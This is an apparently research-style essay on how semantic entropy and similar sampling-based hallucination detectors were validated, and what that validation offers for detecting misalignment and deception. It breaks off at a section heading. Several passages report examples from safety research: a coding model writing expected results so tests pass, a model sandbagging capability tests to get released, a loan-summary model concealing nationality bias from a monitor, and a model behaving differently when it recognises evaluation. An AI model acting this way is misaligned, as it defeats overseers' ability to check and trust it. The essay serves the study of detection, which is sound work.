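# What the validation of sampling-based hallucination detectors teaches about detecting AI misalignment

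## How repeated sampling flags a hallucination, and what misalignment means

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods as if they were facts. Some detectors look for hallucinations without consulting any outside source, by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. They treat agreement as reassuring and disagreement as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a prominent method of this kind, called semantic entropy, on five sets of questions with reference answers. It separated wrong answers from right ones better than the alternatives they tried.

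Misalignment is a different kind of failure, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. A detector that takes little compute would be useful here too. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a deception detector with any signal would be useful, both in safety tests and after release, and that the main bottleneck is finding cases on which to evaluate one. How much of the validation done for hallucination detectors can researchers reuse for misalignment detectors?

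Farquhar and colleagues never proposed semantic entropy as a way to detect misalignment. They set aside models that systematically mislead the user, reasoning that a different mechanism produces similar symptoms. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post about the paper by OATML, the Oxford research group behind it, lists "deliberate" deception among the things the method will not catch. The tools used to validate the detector might still transfer, namely the reference answers, the marking procedure, and the scores for how well the warnings match the errors.

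### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. A different pick early in a sentence can change the rest of it, so two runs of the same prompt can produce incompatible claims.

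Temperature, usually written T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1, but move to about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and to about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can return varying answers even then. The random seed is the starting number for the generator that makes the draws. If an experimenter changes only the seed, any change in the answer comes from chance.

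Chance affects some of a model's answers more than others. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentions the player puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the model has no particular person to go on, so the probability spreads over many professions, and the one sampled may well be wrong. Sampling-based detection relies on this link between flat distributions and false statements, but the link comes from missing knowledge. If a model has firmly learned a falsehood, its distribution isn't flat and so doesn't reveal the error.

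### Semantic entropy, step by step

Variation in a model's wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94 for these three strings. But the first two mean the same thing. Combining them gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how little uncertainty the model has about the answer.

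The method therefore groups answers by meaning before it measures anything. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question at temperature 1, varying only the seed. They draw one more at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and they mark only that answer right or wrong.

The algorithm then groups the sampled answers. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but is a full statement as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" The algorithm uses another language model to check for entailment. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The algorithm compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group, and starts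 a new group if none matches.

The share of answers in each group then serves as the estimated probability of that meaning. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" The drug treats cancer by targeting a mutant protein, KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose ten runs split into groups of six, three and one.

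| Meaning of the answer | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3065 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3612 |
| KRAS G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2303 |
| All answers | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The entropy is 0.898 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning, that meaning's share would be 1 and the entropy would be 0, because ln 1 is 0. If all ten had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

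This calculation does not use the correct answer. If six runs had named G12D and three G12C, the entropy would still be 0.898. If all ten had named G12D, it would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy measures sampling consistency, which is how far a model's answers agree in meaning when the same prompt is run several times. To find out whether low consistency goes with error, someone has to check the answers against the facts separately.

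Farquhar and colleagues call this way of counting answers the discrete version of their method. Their standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens, averaged over the answer's length so that long answers do not get low weights just for being long. It then adds up the weights within each group and rescales them to sum to 1. The two versions performed about equally well, and the discrete one also works on models whose makers do not disclose token probabilities.

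The grouping step requires judgement. In a hand check of 300 generations, Kuhn and colleagues found that their entailment model correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. In one error, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and registered uncertainty where there was probably none. OATML found the opposite error on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although they are different answers in that context.

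Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of one person may differ only in what they mention first. For paragraph-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model break the text into single factual claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. The original model then answered every question three times. They computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. They report that the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim and were the main source of error.

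SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul and colleagues, is a similar method. It takes one response at temperature 0, draws 20 more at temperature 1, and checks each sentence of the first response against all 20. In one variant, a language model decides whether each sample supports the sentence, and a sentence that 15 of the 20 fail to support scores 0.75. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still includes a variant among the detectors it compares. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. This method uses agreement to choose an answer instead of to raise a warning. The model reasons through a problem several times, and the most common final answer is chosen. This requires a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers, and errors that are spread across different answers.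 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time. The vote still finds the right answer, provided the wrong ones are not concentrated on one alternative.

### Confabulation, misalignment and deception

Semantic entropy is meant to detect only one kind of hallucination, called confabulation, in which a model gives an arbitrary wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The model that answers G12D on one run and G12C on the next, under identical instructions, is confabulating when it gives the wrong answer, G12D. A model that repeats a popular misconception on every run is not confabulating, because its answer doesn't vary.

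Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, has no comparably simple test. For example, a coding model might write the expected test results into its program, so that the tests pass while the task remains undone. Published definitions differ over what has to go wrong. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines alignment in terms of goals, which must match those that the designers intended or endorse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes behaviour, goals and values, but notes that current work tends to emphasise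 behaviour. Detecting misaligned behaviour is a different task from detecting misaligned goals, because only behaviour is visible in a transcript.

Strategic deception is a narrower concept. Smith and colleagues adopt Apollo Research's definition of it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This covers a model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities so that its designers will release it, but not a pathological liar who tells many people many incoherent things, because those lies are not systematic. Repeated sampling detects confabulation, which is arbitrary by definition. Since strategic deception is purposeful by definition, there is no obvious reason for a detector of arbitrariness to respond to it. It might respond anyway, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

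Experiments need cases with known verdicts. Ground truth is what is actually true, for instance that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and researchers check a detector's verdicts against it. A label is the recorded verdict on one case, and it can differ from the ground truth. When two annotators disagreed about a sentence's accuracy, Manakul and colleagues recorded the harsher mark, so an accurate sentence could be labeled "inaccurate".

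Researchers now leave much of the labelling to LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to label another model's output. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and asked for a yes or no on whether the two answers meant the same thing.

Researchers can also obtain labels by deliberately training a model to have a known flaw, then testing detection methods on it. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology. For instance, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with hidden behaviours such as secret loyalty to a particular country. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, caution that testing detection methods this way assumes that model organisms resemble the models companies release.

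### Why falsehood often has an answer key and misalignment often has none

Kuhn and colleagues worked on question answering partly because ground truth is easier to establish there, without expensive human evaluation, than in a vaguer task such as summarisation. A trivia question comes with a reference answer that was written before the model ran and doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. Even without a reference answer, people can usually look up the facts. Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims from machine-written biographies by hand and found 45 of them false. Reference answers have flaws, as the BSkyB dates show, but the flaws concern how to match two statements. Deciding whether Portugal is the country of fado doesn't require a theory of the model's motives.

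Whether an output is misaligned can depend on why the model produced it, as well as on what it says. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts an output as misaligned when it causes harm for reasons within the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. If a model jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the paper considers this a mistake rather than misalignment. The same joke might count as misaligned if the model had known about the funeral.

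Smith and colleagues argue that labelling a model's behaviour as deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. To tell which, an observer would need to see more than one episode, including, for example, whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. Reading the summaries does not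 settle whether the model planned the concealment or acquired an unplanned habit of harsher phrasing. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit but want further investigation.

More careful annotation would not remove this difficulty, because part of the dispute is conceptual. Thormann (2026) notes that philosophers and researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to attribute beliefs and intentions to language models. A further, practical problem is that some models recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, whereas a wrong date is equally wrong in a test and in everyday use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being in an evaluation that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

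Some misaligned behavior can be checked against an answer key. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a different yes-or-no indicator for each kind of model organism. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the indicator is whether the model confirms an incorrect answer. This works because the questions have known answers. A claim that the model flatters users to gain their trust for some later purpose would need quite different evidence.

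## How semantic entropy was validated

Semantic entropy does not use the correct answer, so researchers could validate it only by comparing it with a record of which answers were wrong across thousands of questions.

Kuhn and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the model answers from memory, and CoQA, whose questions are about a paragraph the model can read. They counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer. To check this rule, they marked 200 answers by hand, and the rule's results matched theirs on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. When their largest model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right.

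The word-overlap rule stopped working once answers grew longer. For the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues asked models to reply in a complete sentence. A sentence shares few of its words with a reference answer like "Portugal", even when it is correct, so they had GPT-4 mark the answers.

### Questions, answers and marks

Farquhar and colleagues kept TriviaQA and added four question sets: SQuAD (general knowledge, from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They drew 400 test questions from each of the five sets, and another 400 for the rival methods that need training. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which gave 30 combinations of task and model and 12,000 answers to mark. They computed the entropy for each answer from ten samples.

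SQuAD normally comes with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld all such passages because the models made too few mistakes with them to test the detector. They could get more errors just by making the questions harder. Researchers have no equally simple way to get more misaligned behaviour, which is one reason they train model organisms.

GPT-4 marked each low-temperature answer by comparing it with the reference answer. If a question had several reference answers, matching any of them was enough. Farquhar and colleagues then checked automatic marks against human judgement, and kept GPT-4 because it gave the best results.

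One language model therefore produced the answers, a second grouped them by meaning, and a third, GPT-4, marked them. In Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, Karin Verspoor of RMIT University, who wrote a commentary on the paper for *Nature*, objected that this "does seem circular, and might be biased". GPT-4 only had to compare two statements, one of which came from outside the models, so it did not have to supply the facts itself, and the arrangement isn't circular in the worst sense.

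A subtler problem is that the grouping and marking models could make the same mistake, since both tasks depend on whether two statements mean the same thing. For example, the grouping model might separate the year from the full date, as in the BSkyB example, and the marking model might also reject the full date because the reference gives only the year. Entropy and recorded error would then both rise even though the answer was correct, making the detector look better than it is. Having humans check the marks protects against this, and later work has raised more doubts about automatic marking.

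### AUROC and rejection accuracy

The last step is to measure how well the questions' entropies correspond to their marks. An invented example with five questions shows how the two main scores work.

| Question | How the ten samples split by meaning | Entropy | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | correct |
| B | 9, 1 | 0.33 | correct |
| C | 8, 2 | 0.50 | incorrect |
| D | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | correct |
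| E | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | incorrect |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector flags against the share of right answers it flags, as the threshold for flagging loosens. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs. E has higher entropy than all three right answers, and C has higher entropy than A and B but not D. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

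AUROC doesn't depend on the number of wrong answers, because it compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time. It also doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show how likely an answer with an entropy of 0.90 is to be wrong.

Rejection accuracy measures how much a user would gain by acting on the warnings. At X%, it is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the lowest entropy, when the system refuses the rest. In the example, the model gets 60% right if it answers everything. Refusing E raises accuracy to 75%. Refusing D as well lowers it to 67%, because the model had answered D correctly, and refusing C too raises it to 100%. The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises accuracy across all the cut-offs. Averaging the accuracies at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% gives about 0.80.

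An AURAC of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing the model's overall accuracy. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a detector that assigns scores at random would get an AURAC of about 0.60, because refusing questions at random leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. The same detector would get about 0.90 on a model that is right 90% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues note that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's overall accuracy. Researchers still report both, as in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025).

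### Results on the five question sets

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other ways of predicting errors. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the scores were as follows.

| Method | Basis of the warning | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Variation in wording across ten samples | 0.691 |
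| Embedding regression | A classifier that learns from answers with known marks | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers, followed by its best answer, and asks whether the best answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". The prompt also contains up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts, so the method needs some labels. Embedding regression needs more. It trains a simple classifier on the model's final hidden state (the numbers the network computes just before producing output) to predict whether the answer will be right.

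An AUROC of 0.790 means that, given one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about 79 times in 100. That makes it useful, but not reliable enough to settle whether any single answer is wrong. The score was stable, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive for "very capable honest models". Honesty matters here because P(True) relies on the model's report about itself.

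"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the averages without standard errors, on the grounds that the spread mostly reflects the choice of models and question sets. It treats a consistent ranking of the methods across question sets as better evidence. That seems reasonable for a nine-point lead measured on 12,000 answers, but it would be a weak defence of a lead of one or two points.

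When Farquhar and colleagues trained the embedding regression classifier on one question set and tested it on another, its performance fell. Semantic entropy has no training set, so it cannot fail in this way. It outperformed the classifier even when the training and test questions came from the same set.

### Biographies marked by hand

Each question in the five sets asks for a single fact. To test longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers themselves labelled the 150 claims taken from these biographies, 45 of which were false. Because they didn't use an automatic grader to label the claims, this is the cleanest part of the paper, but it is also the smallest. Claims about the same person also tend to be right or wrong together, so 150 claims about 21 people provide less information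 than 150 unrelated claims would.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers used the discrete version of their method. This version had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both an adapted P(True) and a baseline that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most doubtful.

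GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions, so the researchers added a rule. If more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. Without the rule, matching refusals could have counted as agreement and made the claim look safe. The researchers had to recognise for themselves that this kind of agreement was uninformative.

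Manakul and colleagues had run a larger test of the same type in 2023 for SelfCheckGPT. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about individuals, and people with an encyclopedia to consult labelled all 1,908 sentences. These people judged 39.9% of the sentences to be majorly inaccurate, 33.1% to have minor inaccuracies and 27.0% to be accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.748 on accurate versus inaccurate and 0.595 when they also had to separate major errors from minor ones.

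The best variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences. This score is the area under the precision-recall curve, not an AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the detector flags. A random detector would be expected to score 72.96, because 72.96% of the sentences were inaccurate. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.51.

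Manakul and colleagues also tested how well samples can substitute for a factual reference. They replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article and checked each sentence against that. The score for finding inaccurate sentences barely changed, from 93.42 to 93.59, so the samples were almost as good as the reference text for this task. They were clearly worse on a harder task, finding major errors in passages that were not entirely made up, where using the reference text raised the score from 53.19 to 65.26.

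### Incorrect is not the same as confabulated

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, but all their labels, whether from GPT-4 or from humans in the biography test, recorded only whether an answer was right or wrong. A wrong answer received the same label whether it came from arbitrary guessing, a misconception the model learned in training, or a repeated slip in reasoning.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose the example above had a sixth question, F, on which all ten samples repeat one popular misconception. Its entropy is 0 and its answer is marked incorrect. There are now nine pairs. F ties with A and ranks below B and D, so it adds only half a point, and the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 5.5/9, or 0.61, even though the detector works exactly as before on the cases it was built for. Question D lowers the score for a different reason. Its samples vary, so the detector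 is right to report uncertainty, but the marked answer happened to be correct.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. This is fair as long as the labels contain no errors that favour the detector, such as the shared mistakes about dates described earlier. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because embedding regression can learn to detect other kinds of mistakes and still performed worse than semantic entropy. That argument is suggestive but indirect, since a simple classifier with a few hundred training examples might perform worse for many reasons.

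Using labels for confabulation itself would have meant testing the detector partly against itself. To decide whether a wrong answer is arbitrary, someone would have to run the question again and see whether the answer changes, which is what semantic entropy measures. The label "incorrect" did not exactly match confabulation, but it came from outside the model and did not depend on the theory behind the detector. A researcher looking for misalignment faces the same choice, usually without a good outside label.

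### Repeats on newer models and other subjects

Later researchers reused this procedure, often with little change. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, kept the ten samples, four of the five question sets and the use of GPT-4 to mark sentence-length answers. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether its semantic entropy would be high, which removes the need to sample repeatedly for each question. On unfamiliar question sets, the classifier did better than ones trained on correctness labels, but not as well as full sampling. The researchers needed reference answers only to test the classifier, not to train it.

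Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, showed that a better estimate of semantic entropy detects hallucinations equally well, as measured by AUROC, with only 59% as many samples. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* applied the method to examination questions for obstetricians and gynaecologists, running each question through GPT-4o ten times. Certified specialists judged the answers to 105 of the questions, which amateurs could not have done.

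Scores have varied more in these repeats than in the 2024 paper. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy from about 0.65 to 0.88 for small recent models answering trivia, biology and medical questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on the medical set. A detector that has done well on trivia therefore still needs testing on medical questions before clinical use.

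A fresh test also needs enough correct and incorrect answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on two small models with 200 TriviaQA questions each, but one model answered only 12 correctly (6.0%) and the other only 5 (2.5%). On the first model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.499 to 0.859, or from chance to very good. A simple comparison of wording ranked first on that model and semantic entropy ranked first on the other, but the intervals overlap too much for either ranking to mean much. A search for rare misconduct would have few bad cases rather than few correct answers, and the intervals would widen in the same way.

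### What the authors left out

Farquhar and colleagues set aside models that systematically mislead the user, consistent errors learned from bad data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Kuhn and colleagues had already written in 2023 that semantic entropy does not protect against deception. In a blog post about the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method lets a user be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error.

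Farquhar said more bluntly in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". Verspoor similarly said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space".

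These limits rest on reasoning about mechanisms. None of the experiments included a model known to be lying for a reward, so the paper contains no measurement of how semantic entropy behaves on one. To find out, a researcher would have to rebuild the validation around a different target, and would need to supply or replace each of its parts:

- reference answers that exist before the model runs and don't depend on it
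- a grader that turns each answer into a label
- a human check of the grader
- plentiful cases of both kinds, bad and good
- a ranking score, here AUROC
- an accuracy curve showing what users gain if the system refuses the most doubtful cases
- a test on new domains

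## False answers that repeat across samples

Farquhar and colleagues did not expect semantic entropy to catch errors that a model makes consistently. When the errors are factual, researchers can use an answer key to measure how often these errors occur and how well the detector does on them.

### Why agreement gives no warning

Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. If a model always says the capital of France is Paris and the capital of Australia is Sydney (it is Canberra), any threshold that flags Sydney also flags Paris and every other unanimous answer. If a test set contains only questions with unanimous answers, every right answer ties with every wrong one, and the AUROC is 0.5. SelfCheckGPT has the same limit, because a false sentence that all 20 samples support gets the same score as a true sentence that they all support.

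Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. Suppose one model wrongly answers "Sydney" with probability 0.95, and another correctly answers "Paris" with the same probability. In both cases, ten samples all match about 60% of the time, and a hundred almost certainly include a different city. Extra samples give a better estimate of how concentrated the answers are, but that doesn't help separate true answers from false ones when both are equally concentrated. The error rate among unanimous answers depends on the model and the questions, and measuring it requires reference answers.

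### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model demonstrably could answer. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they sampled one answer at temperature 0 and five at temperature 0.5, and kept the question only if all six matched the reference answer. The base models met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the Natural Questions ones.

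The researchers then put the same questions inside different prompts, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The answers to 3% to 14% of the questions became wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Llama, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

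They measured the model's certainty in these wrong answers by the probability of the first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. The share of wrong answers that fell on the "certain" side ranged from 9% to 43% across measures, models and question sets. With semantic entropy, the share for Mistral was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, and for its instruction-tuned version it was 23% and 31%.

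The 9% to 43% range excludes every question that a model got wrong six times out of six, which was about 30% of TriviaQA and over 60% of Natural Questions. Questions on which the model had firmly learned a falsehood would be among those excluded, so the range doesn't measure how common learned misconceptions are. An error also counted as "certain" if it passed a threshold, so the samples behind it need not have been unanimous.

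Because the wrong answers appeared when the prompt changed, a detector might catch some of them by varying the wording as well as the seed. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives an idea of how many. It compared a prompt in the voice of a child doing a school project with a story about two students, Alice and Bob, that contained deliberate typing mistakes. It measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap between the confident errors under the two prompts was 16.7%, compared with 2.7% for randomly chosen errors. Confident errors recurred far more than chance would predict, but most were confident errors under only one prompt.

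### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, which a model can learn from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting errors on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 on the four models reported, including 0.58 on Qwen2-7B. That is much closer to chance than the 0.790 average in the 2024 paper.

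The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cho and colleagues' labels apply to the correct and incorrect answers that TruthfulQA supplies for each question, whereas semantic entropy describes answers that the model samples itself. A comparison within one model is more informative. P(True), which also relies on the model's output probabilities, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for Qwen2-7B on three sets of more ordinary questions, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The model and method were the same, so the questions must account for the drop.

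Cho and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, on TruthfulQA's labelled answers. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on the same four models, so the models' internal states contained information about correctness that their samples did not reveal. But training the probes required labels, and probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets.

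### Ten samples with one meaning

Training a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer could also make agreement less informative. Simhi and colleagues found that about a fifth of errors from the base Mistral model, which had learned only to predict text, had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

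Liu (2026) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that this later training makes a model's answers so uniform that there is often no variation between samples to measure. Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1 from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, and counted the questions whose answers all fell into one group. The count depends heavily on the grouping method.

| Grouping method | Questions | Share with a single group |
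|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) | 790 | 79% |
| Overlap in pairs of characters | 790 | 40% |
| Overlap in pairs of characters | 200 | 28.5% |
| Two-way entailment, with three different entailment models | 200 | 6% to 9% |

Most questions gave a single meaning only when Liu grouped the answers by embeddings. With two-way entailment, the method that semantic entropy uses, fewer than one in ten did. Liu considers entailment too strict for this purpose. Ten answers may all say that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but they do not entail one another because each adds different details. That is fair, but embeddings can make the opposite error and treat different answers on the same topic as equivalent. It is also puzzling that Liu's share of questions with a single group rises from 28% to 55% as the character overlap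 needed to merge two answers goes from 0.3 to 0.5, since a higher threshold should leave fewer such questions. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

The comparison between base and trained models is more convincing, because Liu applied the same grouping to both. Grouping by character overlap put all of a question's answers in one group for 1.0% of 200 questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. The share was much lower for other trained models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3. Uniform answers are thus a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others. The share also depended on answer length. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 200.

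An answer that repeats across all samples may be correct, as with the watermelon seeds, but the detector can't rank the questions that produce such answers. On questions whose answers formed a single group by character overlap, semantic entropy computed from those groups had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question received the same score. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities within one answer had an AUROC of 0.603, so token probabilities retained a weak signal that the sampled meanings lacked.

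Liu also ran semantic entropy with entailment grouping on 200 questions and found AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51. Liu attributes this to uniform answers, but the entailment models sorted the answers into about five groups per question on average, so uniformity can't directly explain the result. The models may have split paraphrases into separate groups, so that the entropy reflected differences in detail. Errors in the labels may also have contributed. A small language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed only moderately with those based on TruthfulQA's reference answers (a kappa of 0.487).

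### Later false claims in a long answer

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. If a model gives a scientist the wrong employer, it may then invent a job title and a start date to match. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied such runs of false claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search extracted the claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. In the 8B model's answers that contained both kinds, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one.

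Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the claims that directly followed it.

| Model | First false claim (nats) | Follow-on false claims (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

Follow-on claims made up most of the problem, numbering 10,900 compared with 2,858 first claims. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model is uncertain when it first generates a false detail, but that detail then becomes part of the text it is continuing, so its uncertainty falls even though the detail is still false.

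Chakrabarti's entropy calculation allows another explanation. The 25 samples were complete new answers to the original prompt, and an entailment model sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of the 25 mentions an invented start date, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had repeated it. Other samples may rarely mention the details in follow-on claims, so some of the reduction in entropy could come from samples omitting those details rather than repeating them. Farquhar and colleagues reduced this risk in their biography test by asking questions about each claim and treating frequent refusals as maximum uncertainty.

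The table also covers only false claims. The entropy of true claims at the same points in the text might fall too, so the table alone does not show whether the detector gets worse. Chakrabarti does not claim to have shown a loss in detection accuracy and leaves a direct comparison of detectors on these claims to later work.

### The argument that these methods are only clustering

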